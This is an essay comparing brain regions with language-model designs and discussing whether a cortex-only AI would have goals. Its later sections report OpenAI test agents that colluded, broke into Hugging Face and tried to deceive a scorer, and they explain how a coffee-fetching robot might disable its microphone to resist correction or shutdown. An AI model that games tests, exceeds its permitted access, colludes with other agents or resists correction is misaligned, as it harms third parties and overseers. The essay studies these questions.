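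A model can learn to reason without being shown how. If attempts that split a problem into steps or check a result are right more often, training reinforces those habits. DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, without any worked examples. During training, its reasoning traces grew longer and its score on a 2024 mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

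Russin and colleagues had identified a real weakness, and developers reduced it without building a prefrontal module. For example, models' card-sorting scores rose from near zero to human levels when they reasoned in text before answering.

The trace can also be compared to the loop between the cortex and the basal ganglia, which helps to produce sequences of movements and, together with the prefrontal cortex, sequences of thoughts. Sejnowski's *Are brains and AI converging?* likens this loop to the transformer's "outer loop", in which each new token becomes input for the next. The comparison explains why repetition matters, but it can't explain why reward training made models so much better at using the loop, because every ordinary language model has it, including GPT-3. Sejnowski also suggests that the basal ganglia may act like the transformer's attention heads. Other researchers have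 matched them with reward training and with gates that control what enters memory. The basal ganglia now have at least four proposed counterparts in a language model, so it is hard to say what a model without basal ganglia would be missing.

### Trace length and thinking time

If a reasoning trace serves some of the same functions as human deliberation, problems that take people longer should also need longer traces. Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues tested this in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025). They gave people and models seven kinds of reasoning problem, including arithmetic and puzzles with coloured grids. They timed the people but counted the tokens in the models' traces, because the time a model takes depends on the hardware.

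Trace length predicted human response time both within and across kinds of problem. Within one kind, the examples that took people longer tended to produce longer traces. The kinds of problem that were slower for people also produced longer traces, with arithmetic at the short end and the grid puzzles at the long end. Developers had not trained the models to match human timing, so the agreement needs an explanation.

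One explanation is that some problems need more steps no matter who or what solves them. Long division, for example, takes more steps when the numbers have more digits. The study is good evidence that traces do useful work in proportion to a problem's difficulty, but much weaker evidence that people and models take the same steps. It also doesn't link the trace to any particular brain region.

Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, compared internal activity instead. Twenty-five people completed sequences of icons while EEG recorded their brains' electrical activity through the scalp. The sequences followed eight patterns, such as ABCDDCBA, in which the second half mirrors the first. Eight openly available models attempted a version with words in place of icons. People averaged 82 per cent. The three models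 with about 70 billion parameters scored between 75 and 82 per cent, and the other five scored below 40.

Eight patterns make 28 pairs. For each pair, the researchers measured how much the brain activity differed and how much the model's activity differed. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of differences. For activity at the front of the scalp as people looked at the icons, the correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.25. Their p-values ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, which means that chance alone would produce correlations this high in 12% to 20% of such comparisons, while the usual threshold is 5%. The paper describes the correlations as moderate and presents them as preliminary evidence of shared principles, but they are too uncertain to show that the models resemble the brain. Electrodes at the front of the scalp also pick up signals from elsewhere, so even a strong correlation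 would not have shown a resemblance to the prefrontal cortex specifically.

The accuracy scores hint that training on reasoning traces may make a model's pattern of difficulty more like people's. DeepSeek made one of the large models by training Meta's Llama 3.3 on traces written by R1. The original Llama's accuracy across the eight patterns had a correlation of only 0.27 with people's. The version trained on traces reached 0.70, although it was slightly less accurate overall. But Qwen2.5-72B reached 0.71 without this training, so the training isn't necessary for the resemblance.

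### A planner with a prefrontal division of labour

Before developers trained models to reason at length, Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023) tried to supply prefrontal functions with software around the model. *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* reports that when GPT-4 planned a route through a building described in text, it often used doors that did not exist. When asked separately, it could say that such a route was impossible. It seemed to have the abilities that planning needs but to have trouble coordinating them. The researchers therefore built the Modular Agentic Planner, which calls GPT-4 many times and gives it one narrow job in each call.

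One of their tests was a disguised Tower of Hanoi, with three lists in place of the pegs and numbers in place of the discs. A number can move only from the right-hand end of one list to the right-hand end of another, and only if it is larger than every number already there. Suppose that list A contains 0, 1 and 2, and all three have to end up in list C. The planner goes through these steps:

1. The TaskDecomposer proposes an intermediate goal, which here is to move 1 and 2 to list B so that 0 is free.
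2. The Actor suggests two possible moves.
3. The Monitor checks them against the rules and returns any illegal move with an explanation.
4. The Predictor works out what the lists would look like after each legal move.
5. The Evaluator estimates how many more moves each position would need, after the planner has looked two moves ahead.
6. The Orchestrator decides whether the planner has reached the intermediate goal, and later the final one.

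Mondal and colleagues match the Monitor with the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps detect conflicts between possible responses. They match the Predictor and Evaluator with the orbitofrontal cortex, and the TaskDecomposer and Orchestrator with the front of the prefrontal cortex. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Momennejad instead assigned prediction and evaluation to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which overlaps with the orbitofrontal cortex. The choice makes no difference to the program because, as she explained, the instructions to GPT-4 need only describe each job and don't have to mention the brain.

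The planner did far better than other ways of using GPT-4. In the table, "debate" means that several copies of the model discuss their answers, and "tree of thoughts" is an earlier method that explores several lines of reasoning. The planner saw only three-disc examples, so the four-disc problems tested whether it could solve harder problems than its examples.

| Method with GPT-4 | Three discs solved | Four discs solved | Illegal moves, three discs |
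|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 11% | 2% | 30% |
| Solved examples | 46% | 1% | 12% |
| Examples with reasoning steps | 42% | 5% | 22% |
| Debate | 25% | 1% | 24% |
| Tree of thoughts | 6% | 0% | 14% |
| Modular Agentic Planner | 74% | 24% | 0% |

The low score with instructions alone also supports the suspicion that the near-optimal solutions Vazquez obtained relied partly on memory of the famous version, although the two studies used different set-ups.

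The planner's lead varied on other tasks. It found 95 per cent of four-step routes through a building, while the next best method averaged 50 per cent. On problems about transporting goods between cities, it solved 24 per cent and the next best method solved 17 per cent. When the researchers moved the largest reward after the model had planned a route, the planner solved 48 per cent of problems, slightly fewer than the 54 per cent GPT-4 solved when given solved examples. Adjusting to a changed goal is central to what the prefrontal cortex does, so a planner inspired by it would be expected to do better than GPT-4 on this task.

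The researchers removed the planner's modules one at a time. On three discs, its score fell from 74 per cent to 50 without the TaskDecomposer, 32 without the look-ahead search and 27 without the Monitor. The TaskDecomposer had been given a good strategy for the puzzle, so the researchers gave the other methods the same strategy to check whether it alone explained the planner's success. The best of them reached 50 per cent. The planner needed about 43 calls to GPT-4 for each puzzle, so extra computing may explain part of its lead, but tree of thoughts also made many calls and did very badly.

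Dividing up the work almost certainly helped, but it is less clear whether ideas from neuroscience were responsible. Programs that set intermediate goals and search ahead date from the 1950s, and Mondal and colleagues compare most of their modules with standard parts of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward. They found no obvious counterpart there for the Monitor, the most important module, and explain that they needed it because language models break rules. An engineer could have added it after reading a few of GPT-4's mistakes, without knowing about the anterior cingulate cortex.

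In a later talk, Easterbrook and Momennejad's *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, Momennejad presents this line of work as a blueprint for architectures beyond transformers. Developers have since instead trained ordinary transformers to propose, check and revise steps within one trace. Researchers at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that models with reasoning traces could solve the Tower of Hanoi with a few discs but failed as the number grew. The puzzle takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n discs, so three discs need 7 and ten need 1,023. Few people would write down 1,023 moves without a mistake, although Rao and colleagues cite the puzzle as one that people solve effortlessly and such models fail.

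### Slow and fast networks

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) rejected written reasoning altogether in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, calling it "a crutch". Like Riley, they relied on the idea that language is a tool for communication and not the medium of thought. They therefore let a network reason in its internal activity, without turning each step into words.

Their design takes three features from the brain. Higher areas of the cortex guide lower ones, the higher areas work more slowly, and signals pass back and forth many times before a person reaches a decision. The model accordingly has a slow high-level module, H, for planning and a fast low-level module, L, for detailed calculation. Each keeps a list of numbers, z, as its current state, and x is the problem:

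z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x) at every step

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L) once every T steps

If T is 4 and the model runs for three cycles, L updates 12 times and H updates 3 times. Networks that repeat one calculation tend to settle into a fixed state, after which further steps change nothing. In this model, L settles during a cycle, and then the update to H gives L a new starting point. The model can also repeat the whole process, continuing from where it stopped. During training, it receives a correction after each round and learns when to stop.

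The model has 27 million parameters, and the researchers trained it on about 1,000 examples, with no pretraining on text. They tested it on ARC-AGI-1, in which each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, which the solver has to apply to a new grid. They reported a score of 40.3 per cent, compared with 34.5 for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7, both much larger models from early 2025. The result attracted much attention, largely because it seemed to vindicate a design copied from the brain.

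The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, then tried the model on puzzles its developers had not seen. The model scored 32 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*, a summary by an outside writer. The 32 per cent is still impressive for such a small model. But the foundation's own report, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), found that replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size made little difference. Much of the gain came from the outer loop, in which the model refines its previous result, and the loop mattered most during training.

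The foundation also found that most of the performance came from memorising solutions to the particular puzzles in the test. Each puzzle includes solved examples that the model may train on, so this isn't cheating, but it means the model had learned little about solving puzzles in general.

A simpler model soon did better. In *Less is More* (2025), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau dropped the biological argument and interpreted the two states more plainly, one as the current answer and the other as working notes. Her Tiny Recursive Model uses a single small network, which updates the notes several times, then the answer, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. With 7 million parameters, it scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) similarly suggests that the gains in this work may come largely from repetition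 rather than hierarchy.

Repetition, one of the three features Wang and colleagues took from the brain, did help. But repeating a calculation until the answer improves is also one of the oldest methods in computing. The feature specific to their account of the cortex, a slow planner above a fast worker, contributed little. They also gave a biological reason for the outer loop, comparing it to brain rhythms that regulate when learning occurs. When every component has a biological explanation, the success of one component is poor evidence for those explanations.

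A recursive model with 7 million parameters can also need far more computing than its size suggests. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a network that reuses its parameters still has to compute every repetition. On ARC-AGI, such models also solve many altered copies of each puzzle, with the colours swapped or the grid turned, and choose the answer by vote.

### Is lasting memory the missing piece?

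Sangjun Park argues in *Position* that hippocampal memory is "the cornerstone" for AGI. Park distinguishes explicit memory, which covers facts and events that a person can deliberately recall, from implicit memory, which covers habits and skills. The hippocampus is suited to explicit memory. In its dentate gyrus, only a few cells respond to each event, which keeps memories of similar events distinct. The next area, CA3, quickly links cells that were active together, so that part of a memory can later bring back the rest. For example, the word "summer" might bring back a beach, the sound of the waves and the smell of the breeze.

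Park compares language model training to implicit memory. The weights change gradually over many examples, each fact is spread over many weights, and learning depends on correcting errors. On this view, a model could write out the correct steps for 17 × 6 without understanding numbers, just as someone can get the right result on an abacus by following rules for moving beads. Park concludes that long-term planning and symbolic reasoning cannot arise from this kind of learning alone.

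The comparison works well for training but leaves out much of what happens when a model processes text. A language model can use a fact that appears only once in its context window, and can retrieve it from a partial cue. In 2020, Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed that attention performs the same calculation as a modern form of the Hopfield network, a kind of memory that restores a whole pattern from a fragment. Neuroscientists have long used Hopfield networks as simple models of the hippocampal region CA3. So a transformer has something like fast hippocampal storage, but its contents disappear at the end of a session unless other software saves them.

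Developers can lengthen the context window, but a single conversation of a million tokens would need about 320 gigabytes of storage at the rate Dwarkesh Patel gave for Llama 3. Long contexts also give old information more chances to interfere with new information, as *Unable to Forget* found. A longer window takes longer to fill, but it doesn't give the model a way to select what is worth keeping.

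The other common remedy is to save notes in files, or to store documents in a database and search it for passages that resemble the current question. These records are often more accurate than human memory, but the agent has to predict what will matter later. If a customer mentions in passing that she is moving house in March, a person might well remember it without trying. An agent that recorded only her complaint can't use the date when she asks about a delivery in April.

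An agent with files has nearly the opposite problem to Henry Molaison's. With practice over several days, Molaison became good at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although each day he had no memory of having done it before. The agent can read that it has done a job 50 times and follow any advice it wrote down, but ordinary use does not change its weights, which Park compares with implicit memory. The claim that language models have "no hippocampus" correctly identifies a weakness in memory, but a system that only recorded events better would still not acquire skills through practice.

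Developers could keep training the weights on each day's work, but neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums that added one, then on sums that added two, and it soon forgot the first set. James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that the brain avoids this with two systems. The hippocampus stores an event immediately and then replays it to the cortex, which learns slowly from a mixture of old and new events.

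Replay has also helped in AI. In 2015, DeepMind described a network that learned to play Atari games from a store of past moves, sampled at random, and compared this with replay in the hippocampus. When the researchers switched replay off, the network's score on Breakout fell from more than 300 to about 10. Few ideas from the brain have such direct evidence, because the comparison changed only replay. But replay in AI also has an engineering origin. The computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had introduced it to reinforcement learning by 1992 as a way to get more use out of each experience.

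More recent work aims to let language models learn while they are in use. Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google designed Titans (2024), which includes a small memory network that changes its own weights as the model reads. Surprising text changes the weights more, and older contents fade. In *Nested Learning* (2025), Behrouz and others compared present models to patients who can't form new memories and proposed parts that learn at several speeds. The models in these papers were small by commercial standards and were tested mostly on reading long texts and predicting words. A better test of Park's claim would follow an agent through months of varied work and measure whether it improved at the job while keeping its earlier skills.

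### Experts with brain names

Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues put several missing regions into one model in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2025). They divided the layers of a pretrained language model into four expert modules, named after the brain's networks for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. A router sends each token to one of the experts. They first trained each expert on examples from its own domain, then trained the router, and finally trained the whole model.

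The model matched or beat comparable models on reasoning tests. Removing an expert made the model worse in that expert's domain, and sending more tokens to the social expert than to the logic expert changed how the model answered. The last result may be the most useful, since people can see which expert is active and adjust how much each one is used.

Some of this follows from the training, since an expert that has learned mainly from logic problems is likely to matter for logic, whatever its name. The results show that the division survives further training, but not that the brain's division is the best one. To test that, the researchers would need to compare it with four experts trained on equally distinct domains that match no brain network, such as law, cookery, chemistry and sport. Han and colleagues found that ordinary models already develop partly separate groups of neurons for similar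 domains, so building the divisions in is less likely to improve ability much. The main benefit is that people know where to find the divisions.

### Training on brain recordings

Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes training models on brain recordings instead of searching for the right module to add. A person's brain activity produces their actions, including everything they write, and ordinary training data contain only those actions. A brain scan captures the activity incompletely, but it may include information the actions leave out, such as the alternatives a writer considered before choosing a word. Donoso argues that this information could help with models' weaknesses in perception, values, planning and general understanding.

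Donoso proposes reserving brain data for the training steps where a small amount might help a lot. One method would use it in training by reward, which now relies on people's ratings, and the other would use it to teach models to reason step by step. Replacing text with scans would be prohibitively expensive. A typical functional MRI scanner images the whole brain every one or two seconds, so an hour of scanning yields at most a few thousand images, while developers pretrain language models on trillions of tokens.

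The argument shows that brain activity contains more information than behaviour does, but not that a scanner can pick up the useful part or that a model couldn't learn the same thing more easily from text. Researchers have improved image recognition with brain data, and in 2024 Omer Moussa, Dietrich Klakow and Mariya Toneva reported that training speech models to predict brain scans made them better at tasks involving meaning. Neither kind of task is close to planning. Donoso's paper is theoretical and reports no experiment of its own on reasoning.

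Sejnowski has proposed similar training for a different purpose. He wants to train a large model on recordings of brain activity and natural behaviour together, then query the model instead of running a new experiment for every task. He cites Gerald Pao's models of flies and zebrafish larvae, which were built from recordings of around 100,000 neurons and which he says produced behaviour indistinguishable from the animals' own. Such a model could be very valuable to neuroscientists even if it didn't improve chatbots.

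### Real gaps and wrong remedies

Looking for missing brain regions has been a fairly good way to find weaknesses in language models. Planning was a serious problem for them in 2020, and memory across sessions still is. But this approach doesn't show which gaps matter most, because a language model lacks a close copy of almost every brain region. Park puts the hippocampus first. Rao and colleagues want actions, hierarchy and memory of events, and Donoso attributes some failures to a missing prefrontal cortex and others to a missing body. The cerebellum hardly appears on these lists, although it contains most of the brain's neurons.

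Remedies modeled on the brain have a worse record. Rewarding correct answers improved reasoning more than any module named after a prefrontal area, and the slow and fast networks added little to a loop that worked without them. Replay is the best counterexample. It helps because it solves a problem that artificial networks share with the brain, which is that learning something new can erase what was learned before. The planner's Monitor also addressed a failure that researchers had already measured. A brain region is most useful to developers when they can say which problem it solves and show that their system has the same problem.

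## Whether a system with only a cortex would have goals

The projects that borrowed from the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus left out the hypothalamus and brainstem, and their innate drives. Some researchers find this reassuring, because they think a machine that copies only the cortex could become very intelligent without wanting anything. Whether they are right matters a lot because, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) argues, people are more afraid of machines that want something than of machines that know a lot.

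### The cortex as a map

In *A Thousand Brains*, Jeff Hawkins makes the reassuring argument that a cortex alone would have no goals. He likens the cortex to a map, and "a map has no motivations on its own". He defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world, which he compares in an interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* with an architect's model of a house. People can use the architect's model to work out the view from a given spot, or the distance from the garage to the swimming pool, before anyone builds them. The model helps people compare plans but contains no preference for any of them.

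Hawkins gives an example of how an animal gets from the cortex's map of the world to an action. Older parts of the brain signal hunger, and the cortex finds two places that have had food before, one along a river and one across a field where tigers live. The cortex has no preference between them. The older parts associate tigers with danger and release chemicals that steer the cortex away from the field. Anyone who builds an artificial cortex needs a replacement for these older parts, and Hawkins expects designers to choose its goals and add safeguards, as car makers did with automatic brakes. He thinks a machine pursuing an unwanted goal would be unstoppable only if it accepted its first request but ignored later ones, and also controlled most of the world's communications, production and transport. He considers both conditions unlikely.

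Neurology offers some support for separating intelligence from motivation. In the 1980s, the French neurologist Dominique Laplane described patients with basal ganglia damage who did well on intelligence tests and could do tasks they were given, but who could otherwise sit for hours doing nothing.

Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made an evolutionary version of the argument in *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal to fight but don't make it want to. Natural selection favoured intelligence because it helped animals survive and reproduce, and it built those goals into their nervous systems as instincts. AI systems did not evolve this way, so they had no need for a survival instinct. Zador and LeCun also note that female Asian elephants, which are very intelligent, live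 in close groups without a clear order of dominance, while the males fight over mates. They conclude from this and similar observations that dominance-seeking is correlated more with testosterone than with intelligence. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper that examines their view, says it implies that people might have reason to fear an evolved intelligence from a distant galaxy, but not one they had built themselves.

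The elephants are good evidence that intelligence alone does not make an animal domineering. The argument also exposes a weakness in some warnings about AI. According to Quanta Magazine, the writer Yuval Noah Harari told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that evolution shows anything that wants to survive learns to lie. Even if this is true, it applies to creatures that already want to survive, and evolution can't be evidence that AI systems do. But a machine without evolved goals could still get goals from somewhere else.

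### Something has to judge the plans

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, reviewed Hawkins's book in 2021. He accepts much of Hawkins's account of the cortex, but not his division between an "old" and a "new" brain, which is open to the same criticism as MacLean's layers. Byrnes instead divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts with no knowledge, and a mostly innate steering subsystem, which supplies the rewards that shape learning.

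Byrnes agrees that intelligence and motivation are separate, but he thinks the difficulty starts there, because a machine with no motivation would be of little use. Hawkins himself imagines sending robots to build a settlement on Mars, and they would need some motivation to do the work. So one part of the robot has to propose plans, and another part, which Byrnes calls the judge, has to approve or reject them.

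If the judge had as good a model of the world as the rest of the robot, it would need a motivation of its own, and the designers would again have to work out how to supply one. Byrnes therefore assumes that the judge is a fairly simple program. To build the settlement, the robot needs a machine that makes oxygen, the machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant. The judge isn't programmed to recognize a lubricant, so it has to learn what to approve by working backwards from the settlement. When the robot considers a plan in which the oxygen machine leads to the settlement, the judge records the oxygen machine as good, and later does the same for the gear and the lubricant.

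This arrangement can go wrong in two ways. The judge's rule may only approximate what the designers want, which researchers call outer misalignment. A machine that runs a company and is judged only by the share price could raise the price by managing the business well or by tampering with the stock exchange's computers. The values the judge has recorded can also come to differ from its rule, which is called inner misalignment. The Mars robot might go on making oxygen machines after the settlement had enough, much as people pursue things that no longer serve the drives behind them.

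However, a judge could be a large neural network trained to tell good plans from bad ones, rather than a simple program. Such a network might be complicated without having any motives. Byrnes is open to this, but he doesn't know which examples would teach it the right distinction. A network trained on examples can still approve a bad plan that resembles the good ones.

### The robot that fetches coffee

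Byrnes uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell to show how an ordinary goal can lead a machine to resist a new order. A robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, and its judge scores each plan by the chance that the coffee will arrive. The robot sees its owner coming and predicts that she will ask for tea instead.

Suppose a robot's goal is to fetch coffee, and its owner is about to give it a new order. If the robot listens to her, its goal will change and the chance of coffee will be only 0.05. If it switches off its microphone, it will keep its goal and the chance will be 0.95. The part of the robot that judges plans still scores them by whether they lead to coffee, so it gives the second plan a higher score. The robot ignores the new order, although nobody gave it a wish to disobey. Even without any fear of death, the same reasoning would favour stopping its owner from switching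 it off, because a robot that is off can't fetch coffee.

This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that capable planners with very different final goals can have reasons to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, keeping their present aims and acquiring resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed the idea in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named it. Byrnes uses it to argue against Hawkins's assumption that a machine would accept one request and ignore the next only if someone designed it to.

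A more careful goal would help, but a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee "unless I tell you otherwise" could still switch off its microphone and fetch the coffee without hearing its owner object. A goal of doing what the owner wants would deal with this case. Byrnes worries that designers may be unable to install such a goal precisely, and that many similar goals would still give the machine a reason to resist correction.

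In an online debate about his article with Zador, LeCun replied that the robot's reason for staying on disappears once it has delivered the coffee. He also thought that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. His first point is right about coffee, but most of the jobs that companies want AI to do, such as running a business or defending a computer network, have no natural end. His second point depends on how well designers can foresee a machine's mistakes or correct them afterwards.

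The example also assumes that the robot can foresee the new order, has some way to avoid it, and judges the future by its present goal. A chatbot that answers one question and stops may meet none of these conditions. Instrumental convergence is a claim about systems that plan towards goals, and intelligence alone doesn't show that a system does this.

### A predictor without reward

Designers could try to avoid the problem by leaving out the judge and building a system that only learns to predict. Byrnes once favoured this approach. He became less enthusiastic partly because he came to think it would be less safe than he had hoped, and partly because people want machines that act.

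He also came to doubt that a pure predictor could be capable enough. In his view, people think each thought partly because they expect it to be more rewarding than the alternatives. Reward teaches them useful habits, such as breaking a problem down and giving up on dead ends. Without reward, he argued, a system could give an immediate answer, as GPT-3 did, but would have trouble learning how to approach harder questions.

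This claim still looks mostly right, since training by reward did encourage such habits in models like DeepSeek's R1. But models learned more from prediction alone than Byrnes's contrast suggests. Human writing contains many worked solutions, and models already did better when they wrote out steps before developers rewarded them for it. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues reported that pretrained models, if allowed enough attempts, could solve at least as many problems as versions trained further by reward. In the models they tested, reward seemed mainly to make good solutions more reliable. Customers want correct answers on the first try, so developers have a strong reason to keep using reward even if a pure predictor could sometimes find the same answer.

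### Where a language model could get aims

Even without a hypothalamus, a language model can have aims in the limited sense that it can keep working towards a result when it meets obstacles or circumstances change. This doesn't require it to feel anything.

Pretraining gives a model detailed descriptions of human motives. Representing what jealous people want helps the model predict what a jealous character in a novel will do next. Hawkins could reasonably count this knowledge as part of the map. But a language model also writes the kind of text it has learned to predict, so it can both recognise a jealous character and write that character's words. Zador and LeCun are right that AI systems did not evolve a survival instinct, but language models learn from text written by people who did evolve one and described it at length.

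Instructions give the model something to work towards. A model told to negotiate the lowest price can produce the arguments of someone who wants a bargain. In this way it is somewhat like Laplane's patients, who did little on their own but could carry out tasks others gave them. Training by reward adds a more lasting influence, because it can make some ways of pursuing a task more likely in every later conversation.

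These influences matter more in an agent than in a chatbot. Byrnes points out that the prediction "I will move my arm" makes itself true if it is connected to the arm. Similarly, when software carries out every command a model writes, the model gives a command by predicting it. A system can therefore go from describing a purposeful action to performing one without anyone adding a separate part for motivation.

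### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 left an unusually detailed record of AI agents pursuing something their developer did not intend. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of computer security exercises. In each exercise, an agent had to break into a practice target through a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, but it meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

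About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages. Between 11 and 13 July, roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. They gained access to parts of its internal systems and copied some private material. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

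Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They had access to the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included reasoning traces. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the exercises' automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

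The agents had already worked out how to produce the proof without solving their exercises. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the prescribed weakness, and they hoped to find information at Hugging Face that would help them deceive it. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting what they already had.

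METR analysed the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Broader interest in shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
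| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice target | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two accounts overlap, since most of the 100 agents mentioned both. METR's account better explains why agents that were confident their exercise was impossible kept looking.

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning trace, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private data set because it considered this manipulation of a real person. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human about the misconduct, and none did.

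These findings have limits. The transcripts were so long that METR used AI agents to analyse them, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. The researchers did not check the list of reasons in detail. A reasoning trace is also only partial evidence of what caused an action, because a model can write a plausible reason that had little influence on what it did.

### Task, imitation or reward

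The agents may have taken their goal from the task. ndurner's blog post *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t* collects reactions to the incident. One commentator there describes the agents as misaligned in their means but not in their ends, because they took forbidden routes to the goal they had been given. If this is right, agents that could do their exercise as intended should have had little reason to take those routes. OpenAI reports figures that fit this prediction. Of the 898 exercises, 198 (22 per cent) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 per cent of the exercises that the agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved.

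But the instructions also specified which weakness the agents had to use. The agents treated this rule as an obstacle to a passing score, so their aim differed slightly from the one OpenAI had set. The task also doesn't explain why some agents risked their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others, or why one agreed to end its run early although it had a large budget left.

Such behaviour looks human, and Gizmodo's *How Groupthink, Altruism, and Peer Pressure Led OpenAI Models* explains the incident in human terms. Dwarkesh Patel spoke of three successive "AI civilisations". An article by Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, calls this framing anthropomorphic. If the agents were imitating human motives learned in pretraining, similar behaviour should appear in models that were not trained by reward, and it should change with the role a model is given. The agents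 should also have shown a wider range of human reactions, including selfish ones.

The record only partly supports this explanation. Agents apologised for false alarms and pressed one another to keep promises. But METR did not notice any agents benefiting from the shared work while leaving it to others, and a group of 1,200 people would probably have included some who did that and some who reported the attack. Human-sounding language is also weak evidence, because a model trained on human writing will use human words whatever the cause of its behaviour.

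OpenAI explains this conduct mainly by the rewards its models received in training. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing it, but gained access to the hidden original and copied it. Another had to set the time on a social media post. The site gave it no way to do this, so it took control of the computer and changed the time there. Both agents earned a reward, which made similar conduct more likely. OpenAI also trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes that this habit spread to improvised channels.

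If reward taught the agents to behave this way, the behaviour should have become more common during training and appeared in tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI found both when it reviewed earlier training. Cheating and attempts to probe systems outside the task increased, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply. METR also noticed that the agents put great effort into disguising their actions but hardly any into disguising their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read both. OpenAI tries not to train on reasoning traces, and METR suggests that the agents may have learned from reward that scorers don't look at them.

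The increase during training may also have occurred because more capable models find more ways to cheat. To separate the two causes, OpenAI would have to train a similar model without rewarding the cheating and see whether it behaved differently. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so the evidence on this point comes only from OpenAI.

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to break into systems outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions of its commercial products. Hunger doesn't disappear when an animal gets new instructions, so whatever the agents had learned was not much like a drive from the hypothalamus. The result could reflect a learned habit that depends on circumstances, an aim taken from the instructions, or a role that the instructions changed. Even a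 hundredfold reduction could leave some cases among tens of thousands of agents, and in July one agent's messages were enough to attract many others.

Reward best explains why the agents broke the rules so readily, and the task explains what they were trying to achieve. The evidence for imitation is weaker, though imitation may explain some of their cooperation. A useful experiment would give agents exercises they can solve and let them see requests for help from others. If they abandoned their own work to help, an aim taken from the task could not fully explain their behavior.

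### What a lack of drives rules out

The incident offers mixed evidence on instrumental convergence. ndurner cites the researcher Herbie Bradley, who argues that cheating for reward doesn't imply that a system will protect itself or resist correction. The agents did seek access and credentials that could serve many purposes, and *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets this as gathering capabilities to satisfy their grader. But several were willing to end their own runs, and one, which judged its own chances to be near zero, called the sacrifice rational. This is evidence against a survival instinct, though not against instrumental convergence, under which a system has a reason to keep running only while that serves its goal.

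Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asks whether such an agent would resist being switched off if that would keep it from getting a good score. The incident can't answer this question. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, but METR doesn't know why and saw no sign that they had expected to stop.

Training doesn't require a language model to regulate a body, so there is still no reason to expect it by default to feel hunger or fear, or to compete for rank as male elephants do. The agent that started the main message board handed its notes and projects to a newcomer the next morning because the newcomer had a larger budget, which an animal defending its status would be unlikely to do. But developers could produce something like status-seeking by rewarding it, or by asking a model to play an ambitious character.

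The argument does not show that a system without drives will have no aims, or that it will respect the limits people set. Hawkins thought a machine would have to ignore a later request to become dangerous in this way, but OpenAI's agents disregarded a limit in their original instructions. His other condition was not met, because Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, a week before OpenAI connected them with the attack. Zador and LeCun had good reason to separate intelligence from the wish to dominate. The agents showed no such wish, and took control of another company's computers in an attempt to pass a test.

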